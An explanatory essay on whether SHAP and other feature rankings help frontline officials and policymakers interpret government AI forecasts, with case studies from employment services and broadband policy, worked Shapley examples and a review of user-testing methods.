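# Do feature rankings help officials and policymakers use AI forecasts?

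## Forecasts in government and the people who read them

A feature ranking is a list of the inputs that contributed most to a computer model's prediction. Government agencies attach these lists to forecasts of unemployment, child harm, epidemics and inflation so that people who did not build the model can see what the forecast is based on.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, a public employment service in the European Union tried out an AI forecast of long-term unemployment, defined as staying involuntarily out of work for a year or more. Counsellors there have to judge this risk whenever somebody registers as unemployed. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place at six job centres. All the counsellors saw a risk score and a label of low, medium or high. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also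 saw a panel headed "Principais Factores" (main factors), which listed six items about the jobseeker, such as belonging to the over-56 age group, and the effect of each on the risk. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the score and the label. Counsellors in both groups could keep the label or replace it with their own, and then rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5.

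The risk score is a forecast of long unemployment, given as a probability. Software built the model that produces it by finding which circumstances went together with long unemployment in the records of past jobseekers. The model applies that pattern to each new registration. Each circumstance it uses is called a feature. This model had ninety-five features, eighty-nine about the jobseeker and six about the job centre (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*), so the panel showed about one in sixteen.

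The six features came from SHAP, a widely used family of methods for measuring how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For a high-risk label, the panel listed the features that had raised the predicted risk most, and for a low-risk label, those that had lowered it most. For a medium label, it listed three of each. A counsellor who doubted a high score therefore could not see from the panel which features, if any, had lowered it.

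The panel is a local explanation because it covers one prediction about one person. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many predictions, for example by averaging the contributions over all registered jobseekers. The two can look quite different. Release from prison could rank first for a man who came out last month but near the bottom of the global ranking, because few jobseekers have been in prison.

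### Three readers

The counsellor is a frontline official, meaning a public employee who decides individual cases. She wants to know whether the label is right for the person she is seeing and what the agency should offer them. How much she can do about a wrong label varies. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses a model to help decide who enters a support programme called Prepare and Match, and its caseworkers see an automated recommendation with a ranked list of ten factors. To overrule a refusal, they have to contact a special working group. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of the agency's decision letters, cites interviews in which some caseworkers were reluctant to try because the group rarely makes exceptions.

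A policymaker sets budgets, rules or plans from aggregate forecasts and may never see the prediction for an individual jobseeker. Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund has a tool, OTT2, that shows counsellors the main factors behind each prediction and how they change over time. OECD's *OTT2* (2026), an entry in its register of AI policies, reports that the fund also planned a pilot from April 2026 in which the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk would no longer have mandatory counselling. A list of one jobseeker's features is nearly useless for choosing that group. The person choosing needs to know how many people in it will turn out to need help after all, and what the counsellors will do with the hours they save. The Swedish agency faces a similar choice when it moves the thresholds between "too near to the job market", "suitable" and "too far away", which it does partly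 to keep enrolment within its budget. A finance ministry reading an inflation forecast has no individual cases to look at.

In-house analysts build or maintain the model and decide whether it is fit for use, which features to keep and when to retrain it. They know some statistics and can go back to the data when a ranking looks odd. Frontline officials and policymakers usually can't, and it is unclear whether rankings help these non-experts.

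### What the explanations are for

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) identified five uses of explanations in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, based on their experience of more than a hundred projects. They also include one more reader, the person affected by the decision.

| Use | Reader | What the explanation should make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model debugging | Developers and analysts | Finding errors in the model or its data |
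| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators, frontline officials | Judging whether the model works in a reasonable way |
| Whether to intervene | Frontline officials | Telling reliable predictions from unreliable ones |
| Choice of intervention | Frontline officials | Matching the help to the sources of the risk |
| Recourse | People affected | Improving a future result, or appealing against a decision based on wrong data |

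Debugging is the use for which a feature ranking comes closest to being enough. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a police department that forecasts which officers will be involved in adverse incidents, such as an unjustified use of force. The department decides whether an incident was unjustified long after it happens, so a model trained on complete records can rely on an entry that won't exist yet when the forecast is due, a problem called data leakage. Such an entry would rank suspiciously high, and an analyst who knows the records would see why. She only needs the ranking to show her where to look, but she will miss an error that produces a plausible ranking.

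A global feature ranking can help a policymaker decide whether to adopt a model. If the features have intelligible names, she can check whether the model relies on things that make sense in her field. A police chief can interpret "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". She also needs the model's error rates, because a model can use sensible features and still often be wrong. Trust also depends on things a ranking doesn't show, including how stable the predictions are and whether users helped build the system. In Estonia, newer counsellors were more likely than experienced ones to use OTT2's predecessor. The OECD entry attributes uneven adoption to developers having built tools without counsellors.

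Deciding whether to act on a single prediction is harder. Suppose that 5% of households have lead hazards and that a model's warnings are right 30% of the time. Inspectors who follow the warnings will find hazards six times as often as inspectors who pick homes at random, but they will still find nothing in seven homes out of ten. An explanation would be useful if it helped them tell the correct warnings from the mistaken ones. A local ranking can do this when it includes a feature the inspector knows is outdated or irrelevant. Otherwise, correct and mistaken warnings may have much the same ranking.

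Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared ways of selecting jobseekers for counselling in Flanders and found that counsellors appear to hold valuable private information. In principle, a ranking could show counsellors what the score already takes into account, and so what they can add. But with only six of the ninety-five features shown, a counsellor cannot tell whether a fact she considers important is missing from the model or ranked below the top six.

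A feature ranking alone can't determine which intervention to choose. A student at risk of not graduating may be struggling with one course, being bullied, or unable to get to school, and each problem calls for different help. A listed feature may prompt a teacher to ask the right question, but it describes how the model calculated its output. Wan and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that "over 56" on such a list means that the feature raised the model's output, but readers easily take it to mean that being over 56 causes long unemployment.

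In several cases, the Estonian model identified release from prison as a positive predictor of employment. In Civil Service World's *When restraint makes government more efficient*, Kadri Siinmaa, a vice-president at Nortal, which helped develop the tool, attributes this to support that was already in place, including probation, training in prison and subsidies for employers. A counsellor who took the prediction to mean that former prisoners need less help might withdraw the support that had improved their prospects.

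People seeking recourse need still more from an explanation, and the Swedish letters show how little a bare list offers them. A jobseeker enrolled in Prepare and Match receives a letter naming four factors, for instance unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The letter does not give the factors' values, so she cannot check whether the agency has her dates right or learn whether living in another city would have made a difference. Jobseekers the agency turns down get a written statement only if they ask.

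*Too Far Away from the Job Market* contrasts this with a letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about a cut in sickness benefit. The letter gives the rule (work capability must have fallen by at least half), the fact (the person has worked 24 hours a week since January) and the conclusion. The recipient can dispute the 24 hours or argue that they do not show recovery. She can also work out that fewer hours would have led to a different decision. A counterfactual explanation makes this explicit by stating which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction.

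### The case for giving reasons

Supporters of explanations argue that a public agency that refuses somebody help owes that person a reason, and that others need to know the reason to hold the agency to account. The person refused needs it to contest the decision, and understanding a decision helps people judge whether the process was fair. Supporters also argue that officials who see the grounds for a prediction can catch mistakes they would miss if they saw only a score.

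These are good arguments for giving people accurate and usable reasons. Many of the same writers insist that an explanation has to reflect how the decision was actually made. Their arguments support a feature ranking only to the extent that it meets that condition, which is plainly difficult for a list of four nouns in a letter.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, an industry association, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for systems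 embedded in products.

### What "help" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether rankings help arises because "help" can mean comprehension, warranted trust, better decisions or better public outcomes.

Comprehension means that readers can correctly answer questions about what an explanation says, which is different from feeling that they understood it. Trust is warranted when people rely on the model where it tends to be right and hold back where it tends to be wrong. Decision quality is how well final decisions match the true outcome or serve the agency's goal. In the job-centre trial, Wan and colleagues could measure it by comparing the counsellors' final labels with what happened to the jobseekers, using data they collected in December 2021. Public outcomes are the things the agency exists to improve, such as how long people spend out of work.

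Officials can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. A counsellor may report correctly that age raised a jobseeker's score but not know how often the model is right. An inspector who knows that seven in ten lead warnings are false has the right level of trust in the model but still cannot tell which homes to skip. A Swedish caseworker may spot a wrong refusal and let it stand because an appeal to the working group seems hopeless.

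Even a correct decision about risk may not help the jobseeker. The Swedish model estimates the chance of finding work within six months but does not account for how Prepare and Match would affect that person. Estonia's fund expects OTT2's accuracy to rise above 98%, which the pilot is testing, and according to the OECD entry, one day less of unemployment would save around 3.8% of annual expenditure. Greater accuracy will shorten unemployment only if the support that follows works for the people the model picks out.

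Good decisions do not show that a feature ranking helped the official who made them. An official who copies a good model's forecast without looking at the ranking will still decide well on average.

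## How a feature ranking is computed and what it leaves out

The information a feature ranking can add to a forecast depends on what its numbers measure. Two common calculations are permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature over many cases, and Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

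Suppose an employment service has a forecasting model and the records of 10,000 past jobseekers whose outcomes it knows. An analyst runs the model on these records and finds that it gets 20% of them wrong. She then shuffles the column of ages, so that each jobseeker keeps his own work history and education but gets somebody else's age, and runs the model again without retraining it. If the model now gets 30% wrong, its accuracy depended partly on age. She puts the ages back and does the same with each of the other features in turn. She then ranks the features by how much accuracy the model lost when each was shuffled.

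Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before shuffling, which gives 1.5 for age in this case. A ratio of 1 means shuffling made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubled. The ratio leaves out how good the model was to begin with, since an error that rises from 2% to 3% also gives 1.5.

Shuffling also creates records of people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for him is close to a guess, and that output affects the ranking. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Hooker and Mentch that found such measures highly sensitive to how a model handles these impossible cases.

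Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all the models of a given type that predict well. A ranking from one model gives only one point in that range for each feature. The researchers tried this method on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They could not inspect COMPAS itself, so they looked at models that reproduced its scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors.

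### Dividing up one prediction

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In *An interpretable machine learning workflow*, a Bank of England presentation, Joseph (2022) explains it with an example of three siblings who steal apples from a neighbour's tree. One is strong, one is tall and one is smart, and the number of apples each one adds depends on which siblings are already there. The strong sibling's Shapley value is the average number of apples she adds across every order in which the three could have joined.

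In a forecast, the features correspond to the siblings and the prediction to the apples. A model of long-term unemployment might use two features, age and how long the person has already been out of work. In this example, the average predicted risk among all jobseekers is 0.20. For one man over 56, the predicted risk is 0.35 based on his age alone and 0.30 based on the length of his unemployment alone. The model's prediction for him, which uses both, is 0.60.

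If age is added first, it raises the risk by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.35, and length then raises it by 0.25, to 0.60. If length is added first, it raises the risk by 0.10, and age then raises it by 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives age 0.225 and length 0.175, so age ranks first. The two values sum to 0.40, the amount by which the man's risk exceeds the average.

For any number of features, the formula is

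$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, N is the full set of n features, and S is any group of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. With two features, the fraction is one half for each bracket, as in the example.

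### What the software does

The formula needs a prediction for every possible group of features, and the job-centre model's 95 features form about 4 × 10²⁸ groups. Most models also cannot make a prediction when some inputs are missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to deal with both problems.

SHAP leaves a feature out by replacing its value with values from other people's records, running the model on each version, and averaging the results. There are two ways to choose the replacement values. Conditional averaging uses only people who match the jobseeker on the features still included, so a jobseeker over 56 gets the work histories of other people over 56. Marginal averaging, which many papers call interventional, keeps the jobseeker's age but draws the work history from anyone in the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with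 conditional averages but approximate them with marginal ones, assuming that the features are independent.

Several shortcuts reduce the number of groups the model has to be run on. Kernel SHAP runs it on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, such as the job-centre model, uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling.

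These calculations produce local values, one set for each prediction. To get a global ranking, analysts usually drop the plus and minus signs and average each feature's values across predictions. If age adds 0.225 to one jobseeker's risk and subtracts 0.175 from another's, its mean absolute value is 0.20. An ordinary average would be only 0.025, which would make age look unimportant.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) ranks features this way in a study of broadband, for which the United States has set aside about $65 billion of public money. Han trained a model with 65 features to predict how far the share of broadband subscribers in each of 83,359 census tracts falls below the national median. The product of income and education ranked first, median income second, and the share of adults without a high-school diploma third.

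Joseph converts the averages into shares of the total and restores the plus or minus sign to each. In one of his forecasts of American unemployment a year ahead, industrial production has a share of about 22% with a minus sign, because higher production goes with lower unemployment. He also applies a statistical test, Shapley regression, to each feature.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that a global ranking depends on the cases it averages over. The ranking for the same unemployment model could therefore differ between a year with many factory closures and a year with few.

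### Correlated features share the credit

If the model has a third feature that duplicates age exactly, as year of birth nearly does, conditional averaging gives 0.35 when age, its copy or both are known, and still gives 0.60 when length is added.

The three features can be added in six orders. Length comes first in two of them and adds 0.10. In the other four it follows at least one of the age columns and adds 0.25, so its average is 0.20. Age adds 0.15 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.30 in the one where it comes after length but before its copy, and nothing in the three where it comes after its copy. Its average is 0.10, and so is the copy's.

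Length now ranks first, although the model still predicts 0.60 and nothing about the man has changed. Adding the values of the two age columns does not restore the earlier result, because they total 0.20, the same as length, whereas the single age column had 0.225. With four identical age columns, each would get 0.045 and length would get 0.22. Kumar and colleagues derive the general equations behind this effect.

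Whether a copy of an input gets any credit depends on how the software fills in values for the inputs it leaves out. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take a model whose output equals its first input, and add a second input that always equals the first. Conditional averaging gives the second input a nonzero Shapley value even though the model doesn't use it, while marginal averaging gives it zero. They argue that marginal averaging is correct because the aim is to explain what the model does with its inputs. With marginal averaging, a copy of age that the model never uses would get zero, and age would keep its 0.225.

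That works well when the model doesn't use the copy, but a trained model often uses both columns. The two then split the credit, and either can rank below length. Marginal averaging also brings back unrealistic cases, such as the 19-year-old with thirty years of work. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Slack and others exploited this. They built models that discriminated illegally in realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP creates, and the resulting explanations looked fair.

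The order of correlated features can also change when an agency retrains its model. The job-centre model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another. Each branch uses a single feature. If two features carry nearly the same information, which one is used first may depend on chance, and the later trees build on that choice. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), changing the random seed or the depth of the trees can swap correlated features in a SHAP ranking while barely changing accuracy.

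In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over twenty retrainings, either one could come out as the main reason for refusing a loan about half the time. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable.

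Averaging removes random differences between training runs, but it would not help in the worked example, where the extra column causes the reversal and would do so in all 25 models. Treating age and its copy as one feature before the calculation restores the original values of 0.225 and 0.175. Someone then has to decide which features to group, which is hard when features overlap only partly, as income and education do.

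The ten highest-ranked features were the same in all five models that Han trained on different combinations of regions. But the ranking depended on which features the model included. When Han removed the fourteen features made by combining others, including the product of income and education, median income took first place and the share without a diploma rose to second, although the model's accuracy did not change.

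An agency that uses the ranking to check for discrimination may find that a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, ranks low. Wan and colleagues warn that this can happen because the model also contains several features that depend on that characteristic, and the ranking splits the credit among them all. Two auditors who include different features can then reach different conclusions about the same model.

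It also matters for deciding which data to collect. *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once the others are known. The copy of age has a value of 0.10, but the agency could delete the column without losing any information.

### The average case

The values of 0.225 and 0.175 explain why the man's risk is 0.60 rather than 0.20. A counsellor who mostly sees older jobseekers may instead want to know why his risk is higher than that of her other clients over 56.

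The comparison group's average risk is 0.35. Relative to that average, age adds nothing, because everyone in the group shares it, and length adds the whole 0.25. Age was at the top of the ranking and now contributes zero, although the model and the man are the same as before.

| | All jobseekers | With a copy of age | With four age columns | Only people over 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
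| Age | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Copies of age, together | – | 0.10 | 0.135 | – |
| Length of unemployment | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

*The worked example, with conditional averaging throughout.*

No starting point is obviously the right one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral starting point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background data as part of what defines a Shapley value. An agency that replaces last year's records with this year's as its background data will therefore get different contributions from an unchanged model. Joseph advises anyone comparing the Shapley values of two models to check first that the models' starting averages are close.

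The starting average may not be close to anyone's actual risk. If four jobseekers in five have a risk of 0.05 and the fifth has a risk of 0.80, the average is 0.20. Wan and colleagues doubt that counsellors know how to interpret such a figure or compare it with their own expectations. If a list of factors omits the average, counsellors have to assume one, and two counsellors with the same list may assume different ones.

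### The features below the cut

Shapley values add up to the prediction only when all of them are included. Together, the 89 features left out of the job-centre panel could have raised or lowered the prediction substantially.

Han's published ranking has the same gap. It lists fifteen features with their mean absolute values, which total about 0.10. The fifteenth has a value of 0.0026. Another fifty features have lower values, which the ranking doesn't give. If each were close to 0.0026, their total would be larger than that of the fifteen listed.

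The order of features means little near a ranking's cutoff. In Han's list, the features ranked ninth to fifteenth all have values between 0.0026 and 0.0030. A reader who sees only the names might well think that population density, in ninth place, matters more than the number of people per housing unit, in fifteenth. A list that stopped at fourteen would leave out that last feature.

Showing only the top features also worsens the problem of shared credit. Suppose the counsellor in the worked example sees only the top feature. She sees age before the copy is added and length afterwards, when nothing on her screen indicates that age plays any part. A broad factor that the data record in several ways can disappear from a short list because no single version of it ranks high enough. A total for "all other features" would at least show how much the list omits.

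### Contributions and causes

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a model's inputs from the facts those inputs record. Changing an input can change the prediction even when changing the fact it records would not change what happens to the person. In some cases, the outcome that the model predicts caused the recorded fact.

The direction of a contribution can also mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs a diabetes example with two measurements. High values of one raise the predicted probability of diabetes, as a doctor would expect. High values of the other lower it, which makes them look protective. But a model can use one measurement to correct another, and the correcting measurement then gets a negative contribution even if it has no effect on the disease.

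A high contribution doesn't even show that increasing the input would increase the model's own output. Kumar and colleagues give the formula f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, the highest possible. The average score is 0, so her x has a Shapley value of +2. Any change in x would lower her score, though she might conclude from the Shapley value that a larger x would raise it.

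Some features are impossible to change. In the worked example, age ranks highest, but a counsellor cannot change the man's age or the time he has already spent out of work. A training course or a contact with an employer might help him, but either could rank low or be missing from the model.

Policymakers face the same problem on a larger scale. Han used SHAP values to sort the census tracts into three groups and named one "Rural-Elderly" because features linked to rural location and age contributed most to its predicted shortfall. Almost all of the group's 12,826 tracts are rural. But the model contains no data on where broadband is available, so rural location stands in for terrain, the cost of laying cable and the number of competing providers. Each would call for a different policy, and Han acknowledges that the analysis cannot separate them.

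### What else a decision needs

Age contributed 0.225 to the man's predicted risk of 0.60 whether or not he finds a job the following week. A counsellor cannot learn from the ranking how often people with a predicted risk of around 0.60 remain unemployed.

The ranking also doesn't show how uncertain a particular forecast is. The same two features could top the list whether the training data included thousands of men with similar records or only a dozen. An agency might reasonably act on the forecast in the first case and ask for more information before acting in the second.

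A model's accuracy can vary widely from place to place, and a single global ranking does not show this. When Han tested the broadband model on places left out of its training, it accounted for about 57% of the variation across all tracts, but only about 20% among those with below-median subscription, the tracts the policy is meant for. In Vermont it accounted for about 6%. An official there who saw income and education at the top of the national ranking would have no reason to suspect that the model predicted very poorly in her state.

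The ranking also leaves out how much the model improves on a simpler rule. Han compared ways of picking the 10% of tracts most in need of attention. The model's picks covered 38.0% of the national shortfall, while choosing the tracts with the lowest incomes covered 35.2%. Officials cannot use the ranking to decide whether the extra 2.8 percentage points justify the cost of building and maintaining a model with 65 features.

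The most important thing a feature ranking leaves out is usually the effect of intervening. Suppose one jobseeker has a 0.60 risk of staying unemployed that counselling would leave unchanged, and another has a risk of 0.40 that counselling would cut to 0.20. An agency that wants to reduce unemployment should counsel the second, but a ranking of what raised each person's risk doesn't show whom counselling would help. To estimate the effect, the agency has to compare similar people who did and did not get counselling, ideally in a randomised trial.

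### What defenders reply

Defenders of Shapley values first point out that the contributions always add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that write a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that a missing feature gets a value of zero. The second is that a feature's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Joseph gives similar reasons for using Shapley values in economic forecasting.

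If a model adds up independent features with fixed weights, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average, as a statistician would expect. Kumar and colleagues criticize the method but accept that it works well for such simple models. They object to using it for models in which features interact. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, all of them get the same Shapley value, however large or small each one is in the case at hand.

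*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents models in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction gets a higher value than a relevant one. Shapley values can therefore add up correctly and still not rank features sensibly. The examples do not show how often this happens in models that agencies use.

The uniqueness proof also assumes that someone has already chosen which features to include and what to substitute for a missing one. All the reversals in the worked example came from changing one of those choices, while the rule for dividing the credit stayed the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this type relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two rankings of the same prediction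 was below 0.5. *Null importance* (2026) points out that even the meaning of a zero value depends entirely on these choices.

Caraker and colleagues say their proof is not a criticism of SHAP, because the software correctly calculates the Shapley values of whichever model it receives. The problem arises when a reader treats one model's ranking as a fact about unemployment or credit in general. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it is little help to a counsellor who has only one model and one list.

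A more practical defence is that rankings are good enough for broad screening. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend using them to find relationships that predict well, which researchers can then test with causal methods. Han makes a similar case for policy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations in high-stakes decisions about individuals, but Han replies that these explanations can meet a lower standard when officials use them to decide which areas to investigate.

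The broadband results partly support this. Income and education dominated the ranking with or without the combined features, so an official could correctly conclude from either ranking that these two are associated with low subscription. The finer detail was less reliable. When Han used a second statistical method to group the tracts by their SHAP values, the groups matched the original three poorly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Han describes the groups as exploratory and recommends pilot programmes to find out which policies would work in each.

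## How explanations are tested with users

A correct feature ranking can still confuse the official who reads it, so researchers also test explanations on people. They use surveys, interviews, usability tests and experiments, and an explanation that does well in one may not do well in the others.

### Comprehension surveys

A comprehension survey shows people an explanation and asks questions that have right answers. In the worked example, the man over 56 had a predicted risk of 0.60, against an average of 0.20. Age contributed 0.225 and length of unemployment 0.175. A survey could show a counsellor these four numbers and ask the following questions.

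| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature raised the risk score most? | Age | Reading the list |
| How far is his score above the average? | 0.40, the sum of the two contributions | Knowing what the numbers add up to |
| What would the model predict if only his age changed? | The list doesn't show this | Knowing that a contribution is not the effect of a change |
| Would a younger man in his position find work sooner? | The list doesn't show this either | Separating the model from the labour market |

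A survey that asked only the first question would test only whether people can find the largest number in a list. The third question is the easiest to get wrong. A counsellor who subtracts 0.225 from 0.60 will answer 0.375. But the prediction based on length of unemployment alone was 0.30, which is the average prediction when the man's age is replaced with the ages of other people who have been out of work as long as he has. To get the right answer for a particular new age, the researcher has to run the model again.

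Scores also depend on how easy it is to guess the right answer. Someone who understands nothing will get about half of yes-or-no questions right, and about a quarter of questions with four options.

In *ProtoTS*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed 24 users to test explanations of electricity demand forecasts. Their model forecasts a day's demand by mixing typical daily curves, such as a working day with one afternoon peak or a holiday with two peaks. The explanation shows the curves and how much each one counted. Users saw forecasts and explanations from this model and two others, in random order. One of these, TFT, highlights the past moments that influenced the forecast, and the other, NBEATSx, splits the forecast into components such as trend and season. Users then had to infer facts about the inputs, for example "which season does the predicted day most likely belong to?"

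Participants answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, 64% with TFT and 62% with NBEATSx. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because each model also supplied its own forecast. ProtoTS had by far the smallest forecasting errors, and it is easier to recognise a summer day from an accurate demand curve. A group that saw only the forecasts would have shown how much users could work out without an explanation. None of the three explanations was a feature ranking, so the result doesn't show how well people understand one. The questions also have little to do with the work of people who use such forecasts. Grid operators, for example, don't need to work out the season from a demand curve.

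### Interviews and think-aloud sessions

A survey can show that people misread an explanation but rarely why, whereas an interviewer can ask them. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work, so the researcher can learn which part of the explanation they look at and what they take it to mean.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports such sessions with eleven people, most of them graduate students. The participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

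With the photographs, one participant often judged the meal first and then checked whether the AI agreed, whereas participants studied the ingredient lists before making up their minds. Many said that the photographs made the AI's mistakes easier to spot, yet they went along with its mistakes more often when they had photographs, which asking only for their opinions would not have revealed.

Talking during a task can also change how people do it. Eight of the eleven participants preferred the photographs, but 63% of those who did the same task silently online preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk made participants examine the explanations more closely. The online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, so differences between the two groups may also have affected the results.

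Eleven interviews cannot show how common a misunderstanding is. People also cannot reliably report whether an explanation improved their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse.

### Usability tests

A usability test checks whether people can operate a tool. Researchers give participants a set of tasks, count how many they complete, often time them, and then hand out questionnaires.

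In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested DashAI, a program for building machine-learning models without programming. Ten of the 20 participants were new to machine learning and ten were experts. They worked with a model that predicts which customers will leave a company and three kinds of explanation: permutation importance, SHAP values for a single prediction, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. Before starting, participants watched a video on how to produce and interpret all three.

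Every participant who tried to produce and interpret the permutation ranking succeeded. The success rate was 90% for the partial dependence plot and 80% for SHAP. To succeed, a participant had to get the explanation onto the screen and interpret it aloud, but the interpretation did not have to be correct. Most of those who tried SHAP could therefore operate the function after watching a video about it, but they may not have understood the SHAP values.

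Completion time is harder to interpret than task success. An official may finish quickly because the ranking led her straight to the relevant fact, or because she ignored it. An official who takes longer may be reading carefully or may be confused. Completion time is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the decision was right.

The most common usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

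$$\text{SUS}=2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right]$$

Here xᵢ is the answer to statement i. Suppose a counsellor answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 2, 4 and 3. Her odd-numbered answers are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4, which give 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 15 points. Her even-numbered answers are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which give 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15 points. The total is 30, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 75.

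Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Choosing the middle answer every time gives a score of 50. In the electricity study, ProtoTS scored 73.36, NBEATSx 38.66 and TFT 29.74, so users found the two older models' explanations unpleasant to work with. Peng and colleagues had users fill in the scale after the comprehension questions, so struggling with those questions may have affected their ratings. Users can also give a high score to an explanation they misread, because a simple list is still easy to use.

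Other questionnaires cover satisfaction and trust. Abarca and colleagues used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has eight statements about whether, for example, the explanations are complete, useful and detailed enough. One statement is that the explanations show the user how accurate the model is, and the median answer was "strongly agree". Many participants apparently believed they had learned how accurate the model was, even though none of the three explanations contains its error rate.

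Novices gave somewhat higher satisfaction ratings than experts, though with 20 people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Experts were more likely to complain that the explanations lacked detail. If novices are easier to satisfy because they notice fewer gaps, satisfaction ratings will be least reliable among the officials and policymakers who know least about models.

The trust questionnaire had ten statements, including one about feeling confident in relying on the model after seeing the explanations. Researchers measure how consistent the answers are with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. They usually want at least 0.7. The trust questionnaire reached only 0.60, while the satisfaction scale reached 0.74. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations made participants more confident, but every participant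 had explanations, so the study had no comparison group. It also did not test whether that confidence in the model was justified.

### From simple tasks to real decisions

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels. The least demanding tests involve no people, and researchers might check how closely an explanation matches the model or whether a ranking stays the same after retraining. At the next level, lay people do a simplified task. In the most demanding tests, the intended users do their real work. For example, counsellors assess jobseekers.

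Most user studies stay at the middle level, because crowd workers cost a few dollars each and officials have little time. The simplified task is often a proxy task, in which participants use the inputs and the explanation to guess the model's output. Researchers hope that people who can predict the model's output will also make better decisions with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption with their meal photographs.

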